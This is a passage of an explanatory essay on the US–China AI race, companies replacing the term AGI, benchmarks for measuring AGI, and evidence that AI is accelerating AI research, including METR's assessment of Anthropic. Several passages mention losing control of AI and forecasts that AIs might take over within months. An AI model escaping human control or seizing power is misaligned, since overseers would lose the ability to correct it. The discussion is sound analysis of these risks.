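This is negative, and the pause is stable, when p is greater than W / (W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, p only has to exceed 10%. One reader objected that leaders may value winning very highly for personal reasons, such as hoping that superintelligence will stop them ageing.

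A race can still occur when the risk is high. In the post's model, if a country expects its rival to build, it gains by building too, because holding back would not prevent a catastrophe caused by the rival. Another essay from the Lowy Institute, which treats the race as real, uses the term "suicide region" for this situation, in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

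### Caution from the same premises

Several writers accept that superintelligence could be decisive and conclude that racing is a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the winner will be able to disarm its rivals, those rivals have a strong reason to attack before it wins. Aschenbrenner himself expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". Katzke and Futerman add that racing makes humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and that so much power could undermine democracy in the winning country. In their view, the United States and China face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

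Rendall and colleagues also question whether an American lead would make AI safer, as Aschenbrenner hoped. The government would have to use the lead for safety work, and they see little sign that Trump's administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human goals. Some who call for victory also recognise the danger of racing. In March 2025, two months after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote a strategy paper with the researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They warned that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

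The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real and makes an agreement between the United States and China more urgent. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he sees one race between a few companies and another between the two countries. He believes the race between the countries largely explains why the American government does not restrain the one between the companies, so the countries must reach an agreement before anyone can control the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ferguson disagree about whether China is racing, but both think talk of China protects American companies from regulation.

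### Can talk of a race start one?

Researchers raised this possibility well before Aschenbrenner's essay. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Contributors to a more recent collection of essays from Cambridge, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argue that the race framing is powerful more because it can be self-fulfilling than because it is accurate.

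There is some evidence that this is happening, but not much. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which American controls provoke China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan, and China's response leads to more controls. But China would probably have reacted to export controls and chip sales whatever American officials had said.

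People who believe there is a race can also reply that it would continue even if Americans stopped talking about it. If Aschenbrenner is right that China's leaders will recognise the value of AGI once they see what it can do, they will do so sooner or later as models improve. American talk matters most if China's leaders are still undecided. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew.

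## Companies replace the word AGI, 2025–2026

The Trump administration kept talking about an AI race after its advisers had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. AI companies also became warier of the term during 2025. In January, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". In August, when CNBC asked him whether the new GPT-5 model brought AGI any closer, he said AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025).

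*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes the same change elsewhere. Eric Schmidt said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks and the AI researcher Andrew Ng called AGI "overhyped". Not long before, OpenAI's head of sales had named her team the "AGI Sherpas", and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

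Altman's own change was less sudden than it looked. In the same month that he announced his confidence, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he preferred OpenAI's own five-level scale, and said each level was one that some people would call AGI. Two weeks later he was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). In June he told a business audience that the definition of AGI mostly "doesn't matter" (AI Magazine (2025)). But he expected progress to continue at the same rate for at least five more years, and thought this mattered far more than whether people "declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028".

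### Why the word fell out of favour

Goldman's main explanation is disappointment with GPT-5. Many people had expected a breakthrough but got modest improvements and a system for routing each question to a suitable model. Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, said GPT-5 was impressive but nowhere near AGI. The disappointment may explain why Schmidt changed his tone between April and August, but it cannot explain Altman's doubts, which he began voicing seven months before GPT-5 came out.

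Other explanations are commercial. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, called the change "very healthy" because markets reward execution more than vague promises of superintelligence. OpenAI was also renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, which made important rights depend on AGI. Siegler noted in *The Endless Rebranding of AI* that Altman began to say "superintelligence" more often as his disagreement with Microsoft's Satya Nadella over AGI became public. By July 2025, though, Altman was often saying "AGI" again.

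Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected a political motive and told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while still building ever more powerful models. He said it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". A law about AGI is certainly harder to write if the leading developer denies that the term means much. But several companies switched to "superintelligence", which a company trying to sound harmless would be unlikely to choose.

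### Four replacements

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already dropped the term "AGI" in an October 2024 essay because he found it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he defined as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to deliver "personal superintelligence to everyone in the world". He said other laboratories wanted instead to automate all economically productive work. Within days Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's consumer AI, was talking about "humanist superintelligence". Amazon's AI laboratory in San Francisco adopted the most modest goal, "useful general intelligence".

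| Term | What it promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and works alone for days | Who will control it |
| "Personal superintelligence" (Meta) | A superintelligence for each person to use as they like | Any test of ability, and what happens when people's aims conflict |
| "Humanist superintelligence" (Microsoft) | Extremely advanced AI that always serves people | Any test of ability, and how to make sure that it always serves people |
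| "Useful general intelligence" (Amazon) | Agents that do practical work on a computer | How wide a range of work counts as general |

*The terms that four companies used alongside or instead of AGI*

Most definitions of AGI describe how capable a machine is. The replacement terms "personal", "humanist" and "useful" describe whom it serves or what it is for. Those descriptions are more reassuring but no easier to check. "Powerful AI" is the exception, because Amodei set a higher and more specific standard for it than most definitions of AGI do. Meta and Microsoft chose friendlier adjectives but also raised the level of ability they were promising from human to superhuman.

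Suleyman defined Microsoft's term, "humanist superintelligence", as AI that will "always work for, in service of, people", so a system that turned against people would not qualify. This makes humanist superintelligence safe by definition, but it gives no reason to think that Microsoft can build it. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the industry's use of the word "superintelligence" as "better marketing than science".

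### Did the plans change?

The companies kept investing heavily in AI as they changed their vocabulary. Meta put its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and hired expensively. Its recruits included the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, but most of the increase was planned before the new name. Zuckerberg had announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion in January 2025.

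Microsoft's plans did change after its October 2025 contract with OpenAI let it pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman formed a superintelligence team and bought chips for it, though he would not tell Goldman and Kahn how many. The new contract explains this better than the new wording does, since Suleyman had been using the phrase for months before he had the team.

OpenAI kept building larger models. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the company's largest training run "by far".

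### Attempts to measure AGI

While executives were dropping the term "AGI" or adding qualifiers to it, some researchers tried to define it. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) had separated how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks, an "expert" one would reach at least the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" at least the 99th. The scale let people debate which level a system had reached instead of whether it was AGI, but DeepMind did not supply the tests needed to place a model on it.

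*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the researchers divided intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests. They gave models tasks like those in psychologists' tests for people, with a score of 100% meaning AGI. Schmidt, one of the paper's 33 authors, had told Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI two months earlier.

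GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% against the definition of AGI proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and in reading and writing, where GPT-4 had scored 4 and 6. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and did not try to predict which jobs AI could take over, so their definition differs from the one in OpenAI's Charter.

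Critics objected to adding up the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that with a simple average, strength in one domain can hide the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory would score 90%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the same model would score zero, and so would GPT-5. That seems too harsh, because it would hide all the progress since GPT-4. By either method, a model needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%, so the choice of average affects only how far away AGI appears to be.

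Requiring full marks in every category also sets a higher standard than we apply to people. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but we would not conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, proposed another set of ten mental faculties. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026), a model would have to match the median among adults who had at least finished secondary school in all ten. Some of the faculties did not yet have good tests, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for help with the five whose tests were weakest.

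ARC-AGI-3, a harder test from the researcher François Chollet and his collaborators, appeared that month. It gives models unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so they have to work out the goal as well as the solution. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's next model. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

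### Claims that AGI has arrived

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI already existed, but they meant different things by it. The most careful case was *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (Nature, 2026). They proposed three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes for the University of California. The lowest requires adequate conversation, the "expert" tier requires winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the "superhuman" tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two, and argued that general intelligence does not require the third because few humans reach it either. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen, Belkin and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

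Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used a much narrower definition. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take for AI to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. An app that was briefly popular could meet this standard. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

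When Astra came out, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. He noted that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips and would soon have 400,000 more. His interest in selling chips does not make the claim false. Less than two weeks earlier, he had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

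Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", linked that era to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or test for their September claims. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had only formalised and checked it.

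Brockman did take a position on memory, where GPT-5 had scored zero. He argued that it matters little whether a system stores what it learns inside the model or in notes to itself, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Reynolds, however, thinks models that rely on outside storage "fake persistence". People keep notes too, but someone who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs even with an excellent diary. A fair test would compare an AI system and its notes with a human employee over several months. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that whether outside storage counts may matter a lot, because both runs used the same model and only the software that carried its reasoning forward changed.

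### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard for AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks both have done it. In Musser's account, researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance, such as victories at chess and Go, and now the companies are trying to erase it. The accusation is fair only if the same people announced a standard and then changed it because of the result, not if two people always disagreed about AGI.

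OpenAI can be accused of lowering its standard for AGI, because Brockman announced the AGI era without showing that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. He admitted that he had changed his mind, having once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. Altman has argued that people from a few years ago would have called today's ChatGPT AGI "for sure" (AI Magazine). He may be right about their first impression, but they might have withdrawn the label after using it for a month, as people did with earlier programs.

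Such second thoughts can be reasonable. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live version of Turing's test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, although it had few other human abilities. That was a good reason to stop treating the test as a measure of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues have a stronger complaint against sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what models can currently do, because no result could prove those sceptics wrong.

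Some sceptics have been more consistent. In his book on AGI in the 2000s, Goertzel required a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built, and he applied much the same standard in 2025 when he faulted GPT-5 for its lack of continuous learning. After trying Astra, he told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark, which his old definition did not mention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has kept to a lower standard. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things, even if badly, that nobody had trained them to do. He told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or ask whether the machine is conscious.

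Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims, has publicly committed to criteria for AGI, which makes it harder for him to change them later. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten varied tasks and agreed that an AI system completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to those tasks when Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

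## Recursive self-improvement becomes the leading claim, 2025–2026

As AI companies grew warier of the word "AGI", they talked more about AI that would do AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that it might completely fail to do so. Unlike most promises about AGI, these targets had dates, but nobody had agreed on what an automated intern should be able to do. Early in 2026 Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI agents building their own next versions were "an explicit and public milestone" for every frontier lab.

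The statements became more frequent from the spring. In May Jack Clark of Anthropic published his forecast of a 60% chance of strict RSI by the end of 2028, and on 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In July OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) noted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for Sol didn't mention this. OpenAI also said it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

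In September, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on AI's role in their own research, which Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how much researchers gain from using the agents, and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading.

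Claims about RSI are harder for outsiders to check than claims about AGI. Anyone with an account can try a released model and argue about whether it is generally intelligent, but the evidence on how quickly a company's research is moving, and why, is held inside the company. Ball expected the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

### Four claims

People who talk about recursive self-improvement often move between four claims: AI writes code, AI speeds up AI research, AI builds its own successor, and AI capabilities grow explosively. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

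| Claim | What would show it | What people often cite instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Records of who or what wrote the code in use | Scores on programming tests |
| AI speeds up AI research | Faster progress, after allowing for extra chips, staff and lucky discoveries | More code per engineer |
| AI builds its successor | A competitive new model that AI designed and trained while people made none of the decisions | AI helping with one stage of training |
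| Capability explodes | Several rounds of progress, each faster than the last, without a matching rise in computing power | A single speed-up |

*Four claims that people make under the name of recursive self-improvement*

The title *When AI builds itself* describes a model building its successor, but the essay's first example is how much code Anthropic's engineers produce. Sceptics also conflate the two claims. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) ties RSI to AI's growing capacity to write code without supervision, a much weaker sense than the strict one Anthropic uses.

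### From more code to faster research

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before the company released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The claim that AI writes most of the company's code is therefore well supported. But the figure is a poor measure of how much faster the company develops software. If engineers hand over the routine code and keep the hard parts, writing less than a fifth of the lines could still take most of their time.

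The eightfold rise in code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed. Anthropic gives two baselines, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the two comparisons shouldn't produce the same multiple. Anthropic also warns that the figure is an overstatement because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even eight times as much useful code would not make research eight times faster, because of a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten days. AI can speed up eight days of the work, but the other two, spent on things like choosing the question and judging the results, need people. If AI does its part eight times faster, those eight days become one and the project takes three days, which is 3.3 times faster than before. If AI did its part instantly, the two human days would remain,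 so the project could never go more than five times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes. With p = 0.8 and s = 8, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 3.3.

Reducing the human share of the work soon helps more than speeding up the AI. Raising s from 8 to 50 takes the whole project from 3.3 to 4.6 times its old speed, while halving the human share, with s still at 8, takes it to 4.7. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, so the company now also has Claude review proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that doing this from the start would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The ceiling of five therefore holds only for one division of labour and rises whenever AI takes over another part of the work.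 Researchers can also switch to projects that need a lot of code, now that code takes less effort to write.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams on how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and noted METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted the figure in a piece titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. He wanted to know what the question had been and how long people had spent on it.

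In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the survey was weak evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

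The best outside evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

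METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

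The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

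The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of the released models alone. The scores of unreleased models count against that explanation. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

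Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely is relying on a judgement call.

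Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say that Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free use of companies' models. METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

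It isn't obvious which result would have suited Anthropic. A high figure suggests to investors that the company is pulling ahead, but it could also mean that Anthropic has crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets that threshold when overall progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

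Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said a speedup above two seemed plausible. In this case Anthropic claimed less in public than it thought possible in private, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

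### What a doubling implies

Cotra explains that if models are improving twice as fast, the people improving them must be working much more than twice as fast. Models get better because companies train them with more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. If each used to supply one unit of improvement a year, and computing power still supplies one, then algorithms must supply three to double the total from two units to four. Algorithmic progress would have to triple, and Cotra allows for an increase of two to three times.

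Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, and Cotra guesses that about ten times the labour is now needed. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

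Her guess is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, though METR has found such estimates unreliable. On the same simple assumptions, the fourfold gain in the March poll would make algorithms improve twice as fast and models one and a half times as fast. A large gain in engineers' output may therefore speed up model improvement only modestly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Once AI makes researchers more productive, he argues, a company has a strong reason to give them more of it so that they can test their extra ideas. In the formula he borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional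 to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If both rise tenfold, progress rises tenfold, but labour alone would have raised it only about 3.5 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. One could reply that AI prompted the extra spending and deserves the credit for it, but the distinction matters for forecasting because a company can copy an AI researcher more easily than it can get more chips.

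### Can AI do the research itself?

None of this shows that AI could continue the work without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Kirgis and colleagues tested this ability more directly. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how far developers can control language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model has seen. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the result. The originals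 weren't public yet, so the agent could not look up the answers.

The agents were able to do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "highly non-scientific" to draw a general negative conclusion from a few failed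 attempts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score.

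AI is already very good at improving a known score. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

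Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened before the detour, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, about five months later, 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

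Taken together, those two results imply that if researchers choose well in four cases out of five, a model with these scores would do better than them in about 29% of decisions (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would do better half the time only if the researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of cases. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either score, because the selection of cases was the same for both models.

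A newer experiment, reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), also let the AI choose the question. Fujimura gave a coding agent written instructions and a broad research area, then reported every run so that any failures would be counted. All five runs produced a complete paper without research input from people, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a workshop, a less demanding venue than a main conference. Those judgments are weak evidence of the papers' quality. In the NeurIPS experiment, the most lenient AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, but human experts later rejected both finished papers. Fujimura had also needed 13 development runs to settle on the instructions.

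### How near is an explosion?

Ball and Patel think that AI's gaps in judgement may not matter much. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 800 of them searching for small gains in efficiency and 200 looking for new methods. He thinks AI rarely has great insights, but that a brilliant person with many automated juniors may not need it to have them. He is less certain how large the effect would be. According to Dario Amodei, better methods let a company do about four times as much with the same computing power each year. Ball thinks that having ten times as many researchers is unlikely to raise this gain to fortyfold. It might rise only to eightfold or 4.8-fold if people had already been finding most of the available improvements.

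Patel bases his forecast largely on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions, and replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. He also argues that such questions matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and can find out by trying it. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Salvaggio's article quotes only the part about months, which makes it sound as if Patel was predicting that timeline rather than raising it as a possibility.

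Salvaggio draws a different lesson from the same successes. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so he expects large gains in mathematics and code but sees no reason to expect them in the other skills that self-improvement would need. He also thinks that many copies of one model will tend to converge on the same ideas. The agents' narrow early choices in the NeurIPS test fit this worry, although a company could mix different models or keep people in charge of the research direction. He and Patel disagree mainly about how much of AI research a computer can score, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

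Even complete automation of AI research might not lead to the intelligence explosion Good predicted. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) substantially revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately revised his view of what happens next. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

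He is more confident about the first link because of the recent growth in labour. On the second, he reasons that research has roughly doubled in speed without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest predictions of such a bottleneck, though a shortage could still come at higher speeds. On the third, he thinks progress has also been easier than expected, partly because of reinforcement learning, so the same effort achieves more. Sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but deny that AI supplied the labour have to believe that research effort produces more progress than they thought.

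METR found one acceleration, and an intelligence explosion would require more. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it remains uncertain whether it will compound.

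*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's report nevertheless led several forecasters to revise their dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published new forecasts, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that progress would soon become very rapid and that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) had warned in September that San Francisco's competitive culture amplifies any worry about AI, and had noted that the main dangers people predicted in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived on schedule. These points are a reason to give less weight to the mood inside the laboratories, but they are not relevant to METR's measurements.

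A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he was seeing nothing like recursive self-improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agreed that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. AI could therefore transform AI research while most office workers notice little change.

In late November, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance warranted a plan. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart and easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat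 any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

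## What investors are told, 2025–2026

While forecasters argued over METR's report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had to describe its research in a prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before such a sale. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while a company risks little if a blog post turns out to be wrong, so it is worth comparing Anthropic's prospectus with what the company had told everyone else.

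### Anthropic's prospectus

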